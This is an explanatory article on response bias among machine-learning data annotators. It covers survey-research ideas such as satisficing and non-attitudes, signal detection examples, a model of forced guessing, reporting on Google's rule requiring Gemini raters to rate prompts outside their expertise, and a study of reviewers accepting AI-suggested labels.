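# Response bias among data annotators and its effect on machine learning training data

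## How labels are made and what response bias is

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that already have answers. The examples may be photographs, X-rays, sentences or pairs of chatbot replies. Each example's answer is called its label, and the people who supply labels are called annotators. A developer fits a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, then checks it on a test set of examples held back from training. The test set's labels usually come from the same process as the training labels. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) points out that a model which perfectly reproduces faulty labels will therefore do well on the test but still be wrong in use.

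Response bias is one cause of faulty labels. An annotator shows it when their answers depend systematically on something other than the example in front of them, such as a habit of saying yes or a reluctance to accuse anyone. Unlike an occasional mistake, such a habit pushes many labels in the same direction, so a model can learn the bias from them. Survey researchers have studied these habits for decades because they also affect answers to questionnaires.

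### Labeling as a kind of survey

Web surveys and labeling tasks look alike on screen. Both present an item and a fixed set of answers, and both may ask about a fact ("is there a bicycle in this photo?") or an opinion (which of two chatbot replies is more helpful). Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that, because of this similarity, people who collect labels should borrow from survey research. They have particular reason to do so when collecting opinions because, as *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes, the wording and order of questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

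Unlike a survey, which asks many different questions and then stops, a labeling task repeats the same question for one item after another, often until the annotator decides to quit. Survey respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, while annotators mostly judge something outside themselves, although the preference judgments used to train chatbots involve some of both. A pollster might use the answers to estimate what share of a population lacks health insurance, while a developer uses the labels to find patterns that will predict labels for new examples.

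Many annotators are crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks on an online platform. Beck observes that a fixed payment per task encourages fast, thoughtless answers, while hourly payment encourages dawdling. In a study of a crowdworkers' forum that he reviews, workers thought it more acceptable to rush through badly paid tasks than through properly paid ones. However, several of the experiments in his review found that higher wages increased the number of labels but left their quality about the same.

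An annotator's response habit, such as saying yes to everything, probably does harm mainly through repetition. One annotator may supply thousands of labels, whereas a respondent with the same habit is only one of thousands in a national poll.

### Four steps from question to label

Psychologists who study surveys divide answering a question into four steps, and Eckman and colleagues apply these steps to labeling. Comprehension is understanding the question and the options. Retrieval is searching memory for relevant information, integration is forming a judgment from that information, and mapping is fitting the judgment to one of the available answers. People can return to an earlier step, for instance when the options make them reread the question.

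For example, an annotator might see the comment "Nice work, genius, it only took you three tries" and have to answer yes or no to the question "Does this comment contain a personal attack?" The first problem is comprehension, because the annotator has to know whether sarcasm counts as an attack. The answer may be on the second page of the guidelines, but survey respondents tend to skip instructions and seldom click on definitions, especially when they think they know what a term means. There is little reason to expect annotators to read them more often.

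The next step is retrieval, in which the annotator needs to recall the rule about sarcasm and how friends and strangers use the word "genius". They may never have read the rule, may have forgotten it, or may remember only the last few comments they labeled. At the integration step, they have to weigh a rude word against a teasing tone without the rest of the conversation. Someone in a hurry can judge the comment by the rude word alone. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and some described annotators taking this shortcut, judging the sentiment of a text by its keywords instead of reading it.

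Suppose, though, that the annotator has done everything well so far and concludes that the comment is probably friendly but that nobody could be sure without the thread. Mapping now fails through no fault of theirs, because neither button carries that answer. Whichever one they press, the label reflects how they deal with doubt as well as what they think of the comment. (Survey researchers meet an extreme form of this in the non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion at all.)

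All four steps take effort, and people sometimes reduce that effort by what survey researchers call satisficing. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025), drawing on the survey literature, describes satisficing as skipping or shortening any of the four steps and settling for a response that seems good enough. Eye-tracking studies have found that respondents do not read every option in a list that asks them to select all that apply. Respondents also take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. Labeling sessions are long and monotonous, so one would expect annotators to satisfice often. Most of the direct evidence still comes from surveys, however, and Beck wrote in 2023 that researchers had not yet thoroughly studied how annotators speed through items or repeat the same answer regardless of the item.

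### What counts as response bias

The usual definition of response bias comes from psychological testing. Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, in *Response biases*, take it from the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, who defined it as a systematic tendency to answer "on some basis other than the specific item content". For annotation, too, the tendency must appear across many items and come from something outside them.

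Response bias takes many forms. Some people tend to agree (acquiescence), some prefer the ends of a rating scale and some prefer the middle. People who rate others can be lenient or severe with everyone they rate, which makes one rater's scores hard to compare with another's. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish careless responding from these styles because it expresses no preference for any particular answer. The two are harder to tell apart in a finished dataset, since a careless annotator may well give the same answer repeatedly.

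Other things produce wrong or conflicting labels too. Imagine that a website's moderators consider the "genius" comment harmless, and that four annotators nevertheless answer yes:

- The first meant to press no and hit the wrong key. Asked again, this person would probably answer correctly, and over a long session such slips fall on both sides.
- The second is still learning English and cannot tell teasing from insult. That is a lack of skill, and it will produce missed attacks as well as false ones.
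- The third has read the comment with care, holds that strangers should not talk to each other like that, and can defend the view. This is legitimate disagreement.
- The fourth could not decide, and always answers yes when that happens. Only this annotator shows response bias.

The dataset contains four identical labels.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate legitimate disagreement from error. They defined disagreement as legitimate when annotators give the same item different labels for valid reasons, and a label as an error when the reason for it is invalid. Their task was natural language inference, in which the annotator reads one statement (the premise) and decides whether a second statement (the hypothesis) is true, false or neither. Four annotators labeled 500 such pairs and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. A month or more later,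 the same four people judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. The researchers counted a label as an error if no annotator who had given it still judged their own explanation valid.

In one example, the premise was that a newspaper preprint can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the hypothesis true but later rejected their own reasoning. Another marked it false because the text mentions cents and not dollars, then rejected that reasoning too, although two colleagues found it sensible. The other two answered "neither" because the premise gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted that reasoning.

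The annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89%. Removing the labels they no longer stood by raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. So some of the disagreement had been error, and annotators were willing to defend much of the rest. This kind of self-review is good at catching slips and misreadings but much worse at catching response bias, because an annotator who has the same habit in both rounds will approve their own work.

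Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems by source. Annotators may fail to follow the instructions (error); the instructions may not determine the answer (ambiguity); the example may not contain enough information to determine it (impossibility); the answer may depend on personal values (subjectivity); or the wrong kind of annotator may have given it (identity). Response bias is not one of these categories, and it doesn't fit within a single one. It can cause errors, but it also influences which label annotators choose when neither the instructions nor the example determines the answer and they must still give one. In those cases, retraining the annotators will not supply the missing information.

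### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s and 1950s and was used early on with military radar, separates skill from bias in yes-or-no judgments. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who check posts for bullying. In this model, each post gives the annotator some amount of evidence that it breaks the rules. The amounts for harmless posts form a bell curve around a low average, and the amounts for bullying posts form a second bell curve around a higher one. The annotator answers yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. This process is not conscious, and annotators could not report their threshold as a number.

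Two quantities describe the annotator. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in units of their spread, and expresses how well the person tells the two classes apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and expresses how readily the person says yes. Both follow from two rates that anyone can count when the right answers are known: the hit rate H, which is the share of real attacks the annotator marks yes, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of harmless comments they mark yes. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

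d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A negative c means a person says yes easily, and a positive c means they hold back. Perception researchers often call c itself the "response bias", as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* does.

Here are two invented annotators, Ana and Ben, who label comments for personal attacks.

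| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks marked yes (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless comments marked yes (FA) | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion c | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| **1,000 comments, 500 of them attacks** | | |
| Marked yes | 650 | 350 |
| Labeled correctly | 750 | 750 |
| **1,000 comments, 100 of them attacks** | | |
| Marked yes | 450 | 150 |
| Labeled correctly | 630 | 870 |

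For Ana, d′ is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and c is −½ × (1.28 − 0.25), or about −0.51. Ben has the same d′, but his c is about +0.51. They are equally good at telling attacks from harmless comments, and when half the comments are attacks they have the same accuracy, so a manager who checked only the percentage of correct labels would see no difference between them. But Ana marks almost twice as many comments as Ben does. When attacks are rare, as they are on most websites, she marks three times as many, and her accuracy falls to 63% while his rises to 87%. Her skill has not changed, but her low threshold causes more errors when more of the comments are harmless.

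Counting only hits would also mislead, because it would make Ana look like the better annotator. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this argument in *Beyond detection rate* about people who watch a screen for rare targets and find fewer as time passes. They may have become less able to see the targets or less willing to report them. Researchers can distinguish the two by counting false alarms, which rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion becomes stricter.

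Annotators can't answer yes or no without a threshold, so having one is not a fault. The method in *Fairness On The Ground* can be used to work out what a given threshold implies. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless comments, Ana says yes once a comment is about 31% likely to be an attack, while Ben waits for 69%. Ana therefore labels as if missing an attack were 2.2 times as bad as a false accusation, and Ben labels as if a false accusation were 2.2 times as bad as missing an attack. Either threshold might suit some website, but the choice belongs to whoever writes the policy. If the guidelines don't address it, each annotator makes that choice privately.

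Real annotators do differ in this way. *VetScore* (2026) had people score the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions, then fitted a model that places each claim's harm and each annotator's severity on one scale, with a separate set of thresholds for each annotator. The model infers each claim's harm from the scores, so it doesn't need a list of correct answers.

The simpler two-curve version does need a ground truth, and *Fairness On The Ground* relied on expert judgments for it. If there is also a cluster of truly ambiguous posts between the clear cases, two bell curves cannot describe the posts and the estimated threshold will be off. A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the task is difficult or that the annotator is rushing. Judging whether a remark is an insult is also less clear-cut than judging whether a light flashed, and *Modeling and mitigating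 human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) cautions that signal detection theory, though it has worked well in perception research, leaves out several problems of conceptual judgment.

### The label as a measurement

A wider framework comes from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, who treat each label as the reading of an imperfect instrument. In words, their model is

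label = truth + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situational noise

Labels are categories and can't be added, so the sum describes an annotator's underlying propensity to give the correct label, which a standard statistical function converts into a probability. The framework's terms can be illustrated with a fact-checking task. If two annotators both struggle with the claim that a recent study "proves" coffee cures depression, the item is difficult. If only one of them knows medicine, and the other gets a claim about vitamin D wrong every time, the difference is a stable tendency of the annotator. An annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but marks that claim false one afternoon out of tiredness, adds situational noise. For tasks where several readings are defensible, the framework gives each annotator their own truth, which consists of the shared truth plus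 a personal deviation that represents legitimate disagreement.

Chew and colleagues fitted the model to the language-inference data of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, using two definitions of error. Under the first, an annotator erred by choosing a different label from the one whose explanations received the most approval from the group. Differences between items mattered most under this definition. Converted into probabilities, the estimates give an average annotator about an 18% chance of error on an average item. That chance rises to about 32% if the item is one standard deviation harder, but only to 23% if the annotator is one standard deviation more error-prone.

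Under the second definition, an annotator made an error only if they later rejected their own explanation. The chance of error then depended heavily on the annotator and very little on the item. It was about 7% on average, but 21% for an annotator one standard deviation above the mean and 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below it. Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement in these data reflects stable differences between annotators more than the difficulty of the items.

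That conclusion holds up, but their third analysis suggests a more specific reading. They modeled every judgment an annotator made of another's explanation or their own. On average, a judge approved about 90% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter approved about 76% of the time, and one standard deviation more lenient, about 97%. Who had written the explanation made almost no difference. So the annotators were similar as labelers but differed in how readily they agreed that an explanation made sense, which looks very much like a difference in criterion. This probably also explains the second result, since a person who rejects many of their own explanations may simply be a strict judge of everyone's.

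Some of the other findings deserve less weight. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error under the first definition, but an item counted as ambiguous when annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the definition nearly guarantees the link. The estimate of situational noise compares two ways of scoring a single label, not two labels given by the same person to the same item, so it is little help in measuring tiredness or distraction. There were only four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, who are hardly typical of people paid by the task.

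Response bias belongs mainly in the model's third term, the annotator's tendency, which is where Chew and colleagues place annotators who consistently favor one label. But the version they fitted records only whether a label was right or wrong, so it can't show which label an annotator favors. On a balanced set of comments, Ana and Ben would both score 75% correct for annotator tendency, even though they lean toward opposite labels. Detecting the lean requires counting each annotator's errors separately for each class.

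When only some annotators share a bias, its effect can look like legitimate disagreement. Chew and colleagues concede that two people may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as trusting sentences that have many words in common. A bias that all the annotators share is even harder to find, because it produces no disagreement to analyze. The consensus label then has the same bias, and the model is trained as if that label were correct.

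## What happens when an annotator must answer without knowing

People often answer questions even when they have no answer to give. The best evidence comes from surveys. Researchers interviewed the same people several times and compared their answers, and later asked about laws that did not exist.

### Answers that change between interviews

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan asked the same sample of Americans the same policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse found in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so.

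The 1956 answers predicted those of 1960 as well as the 1958 answers did. If respondents had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers would have been the better predictor. Converse therefore proposed a "black and white" model of the public, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and give the same answer every time, while everybody else answers at random.

If p is the share of people with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

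p + ½(1 − p)

because half of the random answerers repeat themselves by luck. Setting this equal to 13 in 20, or 0.65, gives p = 0.30. On a typical question, then, 30% of the sample would have a real opinion and another 35% would only seem to have one. More than half of the people who looked consistent would have been guessing.

Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. Converse checked this, and the model fit almost perfectly for a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the matter. The model fit other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had truly changed their minds.

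These random answers are the original non-attitudes, but other researchers soon disputed this interpretation. Using the same interviews, John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) that a person's attitude can hold steady while their answers vary around it. Christopher Achen attributed the variation to the questions. Smith (1981) reviewed the dispute in *Nonattitudes* and thought Converse had distinguished too sharply between having no opinion and having a firm one, since many people fall in between.

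Converse had anticipated the complaint that badly written questions made people's answers unstable. He searched the open-ended parts of the interviews for people who had brought up an issue unprompted, and their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable. Bad wording should have made their answers erratic too. Wording may still explain some of the instability, because someone who cares about an issue may also find a vague question easier to interpret. Nobody disputes the instability itself. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe typical cases in which 45% to 55% of people repeated their answer after six months, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

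Either explanation makes a single label unreliable, but the remedies differ. A clearer question helps an annotator who has a view but misread the options, not one who has no view. Offering a "no opinion" option does not identify everyone who lacks an opinion. In 1956 and again in 1960, interviewers told respondents that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion, and asked whether they had one before asking what it was. The unstable answers still came from people who had said they had an opinion.

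### Opinions about laws that do not exist

A respondent who changes an answer could still have had an opinion, but nobody can have an informed opinion about an imaginary law. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they favored repealing the fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and 33% took a side. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions", which the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019) attributes to social pressure in polling.

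Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in the same year, used two real pieces of legislation so obscure that hardly anyone would have heard of them. In their national sample, as Smith reports, 26% to 31% gave an opinion. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, later found that a significant minority of Britons would also evaluate policies that did not exist. (An older and much-repeated story, in which most Americans had views on a "Metallic Metals Act", probably exaggerates the problem.)

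Both American teams also tried explicitly offering "no opinion" before asking about the law, which respondents could not have known about. The share who gave an opinion fell from about a third to about one in ten.

Smith describes some respondents who confused the law with a real one, some who inferred a meaning from its name, and some who chose blindly to avoid admitting ignorance. Inferring a meaning from the name seems to have been common. Schuman and Presser asked about the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents apparently thought it was a measure against inflation and supported it for that reason.

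Those answers are baseless but not random. A person who misreads the name this year will probably misread it the same way next year, and the answer will fit their other views on the economy. Similarly, an annotator with no medical training might rate a chatbot's answer about a rare disease as accurate because it is fluent and full of figures, and would give the same rating if asked again.

Less educated people say "don't know" more often on ordinary opinion questions, but better educated people said it more often when asked about the fictitious and obscure laws. Recognizing that one doesn't know an answer takes some knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that the least qualified annotators will be the first to use a skip button.

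People also admit ignorance more readily when a guess could be proved wrong. In a Gallup survey that Smith cites, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced federal budget was. Asked whether the current budget was balanced, 25% said they didn't know, and only 3% knew both that it was unbalanced and roughly by how much. Smith suggests that factual questions discourage guessing because a wrong answer would reveal the respondent's ignorance, while an opinion would not. If so, annotators will be less likely to admit ignorance when asked "How helpful is this reply?" than when asked "Is this dose correct?"

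*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of non-attitudes to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. An annotator who has to score a routine greeting has little basis for preferring one version to another, but must still enter a number. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such cases from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from considerations that matter to them. A constructed preference may change with the wording or the order of the options, but it still carries some information about what the annotator values. They also accept that many comparisons, such as those between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one, probably record stable preferences. The risk is greatest for abstract or unfamiliar judgments, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

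### Why annotators answer anyway

In an interview, the pressure to answer is largely social, because respondents want to help the interviewer and don't want to look ignorant. Annotators usually work alone, and the pressure on them comes mainly from how the job works.

The simplest reason annotators answer without knowing is that the interface requires an answer. Eckman and colleagues note that many labeling tasks have no "skip" or "don't know" option. An uncertain annotator must either choose a label or abandon the task, usually without pay for the time already spent reading it.

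Even when annotators can skip an item, the way they are paid can discourage them from doing so. Suppose a hypothetical platform pays 10 cents for each label and nothing for a skip, and secretly checks 5% of items against known answers. An annotator who guesses between two equally likely options will fail a check on 2.5% of guesses. Guessing then pays better than skipping unless a failed check costs the annotator more than $4, the pay for 40 labels. The same calculation applies to any task that pays only for answers and checks only a few of them.

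Approval ratings can also push unsure annotators toward the same default answer. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, customers can reject an answer and refuse to pay for it, and many admit only workers with a high rate of past approval. If a customer judges answers by whether they match other workers' answers, an unsure annotator does best by picking whatever others are likely to pick.

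Quotas and time limits have a similar effect on people with steadier contracts. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of these workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Some were given an estimated completion time for each task, and more than half of those workers felt it was often too short for accurate work. Only 30% of respondents were paid for time when no tasks were available, so turning down a task could mean losing income.

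Both organizations campaign for better conditions, and people with grievances may have been more willing to take part, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. But other reporting is consistent with the findings. Bloomberg, as quoted by OSnews, reported that contractors without specific expertise assessed answers from Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Some had as little as three minutes per answer.

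### The Gemini skip rule

Sometimes an employer's guidelines require annotators to answer. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that such a requirement had been introduced for contractors who rated the replies of Gemini, the chatbot that replaced Bard, on truthfulness and other criteria. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi.

According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old rule told contractors to "please skip this task" if they did not "have critical expertise (e.g. coding, math) to rate this prompt". The new rule was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors instead had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field.

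Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a specialist cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. Under the new terms, contractors could skip an item only if essential material was missing, such as the whole prompt or reply, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms to evaluate. One contractor objected in internal messages that the point of skipping had been to pass the item to somebody better qualified.

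Google did not dispute the new wording. Its spokesperson Shira McNamara said in a statement that raters also give feedback on style and format, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). McNamara said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate help measure how well Google's systems work. A spokesperson also told Engadget that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only what they understood.

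Part of this reply is convincing, because a person who knows nothing about cardiology can tell whether an answer is badly organized or ignores half of the question. Android Authority largely accepted Google's account for this reason. The reply is weaker on medical accuracy, where the old rule's protection now depends on the note staying attached to the rating. An analyst who sees the note can leave that rating out when measuring accuracy, but if someone exports the scores without the notes, the analyst can't tell a layperson's impression of a cardiology answer from a cardiologist's verdict.

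Ratings can also influence a product when no model is trained on them. For example, a company might compare two versions of a chatbot by their average ratings and release the higher-scoring one. Averaging the ratings does not remove a preference that most unqualified raters share, such as one for confident prose.

Later reporting on Google's contractors has focused more on job security and working conditions than on this rule. Goreja (2025), citing WIRED, reported that more than 200 people who rated and improved Google's AI products, most of them at GlobalLogic, had lost their contracts without warning. Many linked the layoffs to their complaints about pay and conditions. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026), four contractors who trained AI through Uber described better hourly pay than in similar jobs, but also disorderly schedules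 and unexplained dismissals. Workers who can lose a contract without explanation have an obvious reason not to keep declining tasks.

### A model of guessing

A small model shows what these forced answers do to a dataset. Let u(x) be the probability that the annotator doesn't know the answer for item x. When they don't know, they pick option k with probability g(k). When they do know, the label is right. If t(x) is the correct answer, then

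P(label is k) = [1 − u(x)] × 1{k = t(x)} + u(x) × g(k)

where 1{k = t(x)} equals 1 if k is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The probability of a wrong label is u(x) × [1 − g(t(x))], since an annotator who doesn't know will still be right whenever the guess happens to match the truth.

The function u describes the annotator's ignorance, and g describes their guessing habits. An annotator who is equally likely to guess A or B has g(A) = g(B) = 0.5, while one who always guesses B has g(B) = 1. Some annotators of radio galaxies have defaulted to a single class in much the same way as the second annotator.

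Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 items, 500 truly A and 500 truly B, and doesn't know the answer for 20% of each, which is 100 A items and 100 B items. The table shows how different answering habits affect the labels those unknown items get, first with this even split and then with only 100 B items in the 1,000.

| | Guesses evenly | Always B when unsure | Always A when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
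| **500 A items and 500 B items** | | | |
| A items labeled B | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| B items labeled A | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share labeled B | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| **900 A items and 100 B items** | | | |
| A items labeled B | 90 | 180 | 0 |
| B items labeled A | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong labels | 100 | 180 | 20 |
| Share labeled B | 18% | 28% | 8% |

When the classes are equal in size, every habit produces 100 wrong labels and 90% accuracy, just as the invented annotators Ana and Ben were equally accurate on a balanced set of comments. Guessing A and B equally often spreads the errors over both classes and leaves the overall proportions unchanged. Defaulting to B mislabels 100 A items as B and raises B's share of the labels from 50% to 60%.

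Accuracy is also misleading when the classes are unequal. If B is the rare class, the annotator who always answers A when unsure is 98% accurate, far better than the others, but mislabels a fifth of the B items. In medical scans, those items could be tumors. An annotator who guesses evenly between A and B when unsure labels 90 of the 100 B items correctly but also labels 90 A items as B, so half of the items labeled B are wrong.

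The labels alone don't show which habit produced them. If 60% of an annotator's labels are B, the annotator may know 80% of the answers in a balanced set and default to B for the rest, or may know every answer in a set that really is 60% B. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as items with known answers.

The average value of u can also hide differences between kinds of comment. Suppose the annotator knows the answer for 800 plainly worded comments and has no idea about 200 sarcastic ones, half of them A and half B. The overall figures are the same as before, but all the errors fall on the sarcastic comments, where the labels contain no information about the truth. An annotator who defaults to B labels every sarcastic comment B, and a model could easily learn that sarcasm itself means B.

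The model simplifies by assuming that g does not depend on the item x. People who misread the Monetary Control Act were responding to a cue in its name, so their g would depend on x, and their wrong answers would reflect superficial features of the item as well as a general leaning. The model also treats knowledge as all or nothing, but annotators often have a hunch, and the argument for forcing them to answer depends on how good that hunch is.

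### When forcing an answer helps

Eckman and colleagues describe a long-running debate in survey research over whether to offer a "don't know" option. One side holds that having no opinion is a valid response, and the other that the option invites people to skip the work of forming one. Smith cites a US survey in which 4.7% of people declined to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when nobody mentioned "don't know", and 22.4% declined when the option was explicit. Both sides can cite this result, because the extra 18% may have been people who would otherwise have invented a position, or people who had a position but chose "don't know" because it was easier.

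In 2002 the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested the second explanation in nine experiments within three household surveys. People were most likely to choose "no opinion" if they had little schooling or put little effort into the interview, and they chose it more often later in the questionnaire. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, as it should have if the option had mainly been keeping out random answers from people with no real opinion. The experiments suggest that many people who choose "no opinion" could give a meaningful answer if asked to.

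This is compatible with the studies of fictitious laws. Krosnick and colleagues used ordinary survey questions, on which most people can reach some view by thinking, whereas a resident of Cincinnati could not have worked out what the Public Affairs Act did. The same distinction applies to labeling. An annotator may hesitate over a long comment because reading it carefully is tedious, or because the comment is ambiguous without the rest of the conversation. Insisting on an answer will improve the label only in the first case.

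People answer "don't know" for different reasons. Smith reports that respondents in the 1956 and 1960 election surveys could say either that they had no opinion or that they were unsure because it depended. Among those who took no side, about 34% in 1956 and 41% in 1960 said it depended. In a national survey about wind energy, interviewers classified 45% of the "don't knows" as ambivalent. Such people have considered the question and see merit in both answers. Discarding their responses along with those of people who know nothing would lose information, but forcing them to pick a side also loses some.

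The amount of information lost by letting annotators decline items depends on how often they would have been right. Suppose annotators would decline 200 items but would label 70% of them correctly if required to answer. Letting them decline avoids 60 wrong labels but loses 140 correct ones. If several annotators label each item and their mistakes are independent, their answers could be combined into a much more accurate label. If they would be right only half the time when choosing between two equally common labels, their answers would be no better than chance, and letting them decline would lose no information. A developer can estimate how often annotators would be right by requiring answers on a sample of items with known labels and asking how confident they were in each answer.

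Experiments on perception suggest that people can guess more accurately than they think. In the 1880s Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow asked observers which of two almost equal pressures on a finger was heavier. The observers did better than chance even when they reported no confidence. If they had been free to say "I can't tell", the experiment would not have recorded the information in those guesses.

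Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, has a further reason to force choices. In a yes-or-no task, the answer depends on the annotator's criterion. In a two-alternative task, the experimenter presents two stimuli, exactly one of which contains the target, and asks which one it is. A general readiness to say yes favors both stimuli equally, so it drops out of the comparison. In the two-curve model from signal detection theory, an observer with no preference for either position is right with probability

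Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the given point, and d′ is the observer's sensitivity. The criterion c does not appear in the formula.

Ana and Ben share a d′ of 1.53. If they were shown one real attack and one harmless comment side by side, each would pick out the attack about 86% of the time, and the difference between their thresholds would no longer matter.

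Forced comparison achieves this under conditions that annotation tasks often don't meet. The experimenter knows that exactly one of the stimuli contains the target, so there is always a right answer. Two chatbot replies may be equally good, and a person comparing them may then choose the one on the left or the longer one. Randomizing the order keeps a preference for the left from always favoring the same reply, but the dataset still contains a choice where the annotator had no preference. Comparisons also can't replace the threshold a website needs for removing comments, because knowing that one comment is more hostile than another doesn't settle whether to remove either.

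Forcing a choice therefore makes sense when the item contains enough information for a qualified annotator to do better than chance and the main danger is that people will avoid the effort. Letting annotators decline makes sense when the information or expertise is missing, because the label can then reflect only a habit or a superficial cue. This option is especially valuable when someone else could answer the item properly, as the contractor who objected to Gemini's new rule pointed out.

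Whether annotators should be allowed to skip can differ between questions about the same item. Google had a reasonable case for requiring someone with no medical training to rate the layout and clarity of a cardiology answer, but a much weaker case for accepting that person's rating of its accuracy. A form with separate questions on clarity and accuracy, and a skip option only for accuracy, would collect the useful clarity rating without forcing the annotator to guess about accuracy.

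## Yes-saying, saved effort and task layout

Annotators also give biased labels to items they could have judged correctly. A person who can recognize an insult may still answer "yes" because the question suggests it, or "no" because "yes" leads to more questions. The labels that these habits inflate often depend on how the developer set up the task.

### Acquiescence

Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes or agree regardless of the question's content. It probably happens partly because agreeing takes less effort. The question "Is this comment a personal attack?" brings one possibility to the annotator's mind, and finding something that fits it is easier than looking for reasons against it.

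The wording of the question determines which label acquiescence inflates. Suppose a website has 1,000 comments, 100 of them personal attacks, and assigns each comment to one annotator at random. A tenth of the annotators say yes to everything, and the rest make no mistakes. If the question is "Is this comment a personal attack?", the dataset will label about 190 comments as attacks, and almost half of those will be harmless. If the question is "Is this comment acceptable?", it will label only about 90 as attacks, because the yes-sayers will approve about ten real ones.

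Direct evidence of acquiescence in labeling is scarce. Researchers have more often studied a related tendency, in which annotators accept labels that a model has proposed.

### Accepting a suggested label

In pre-annotation, a model proposes a label and a person checks it. This is usually cheaper than labeling from scratch, but the annotator then has to judge whether each proposed label is correct, and saying yes takes the least work.

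Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, draw on research about checking survey coding to explain why reviewers accept wrong suggestions. In this account, people try to save effort and rely on shortcuts such as first impressions. They are less critical of a source they like or trust. They also expect a system's output to follow some logic, even when its errors are random.

To test these ideas, Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online research. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. Scopes are standard categories of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys. The researchers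 wrote the statements themselves, without using an AI, and planted the kinds of errors that language models had made on similar tables.

They randomized three features of the task:

- Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

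Only the last seven tables counted toward a participant's score. Four of them had wrong suggestions and three had correct ones, so someone who accepted everything would score 43% and someone who rejected everything would score 57%.

Participants who had to type a corrected value accepted more of the wrong suggestions, as the researchers had predicted, but also more of the correct ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66% (p = 0.028), but a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent showed no difference in accuracy.

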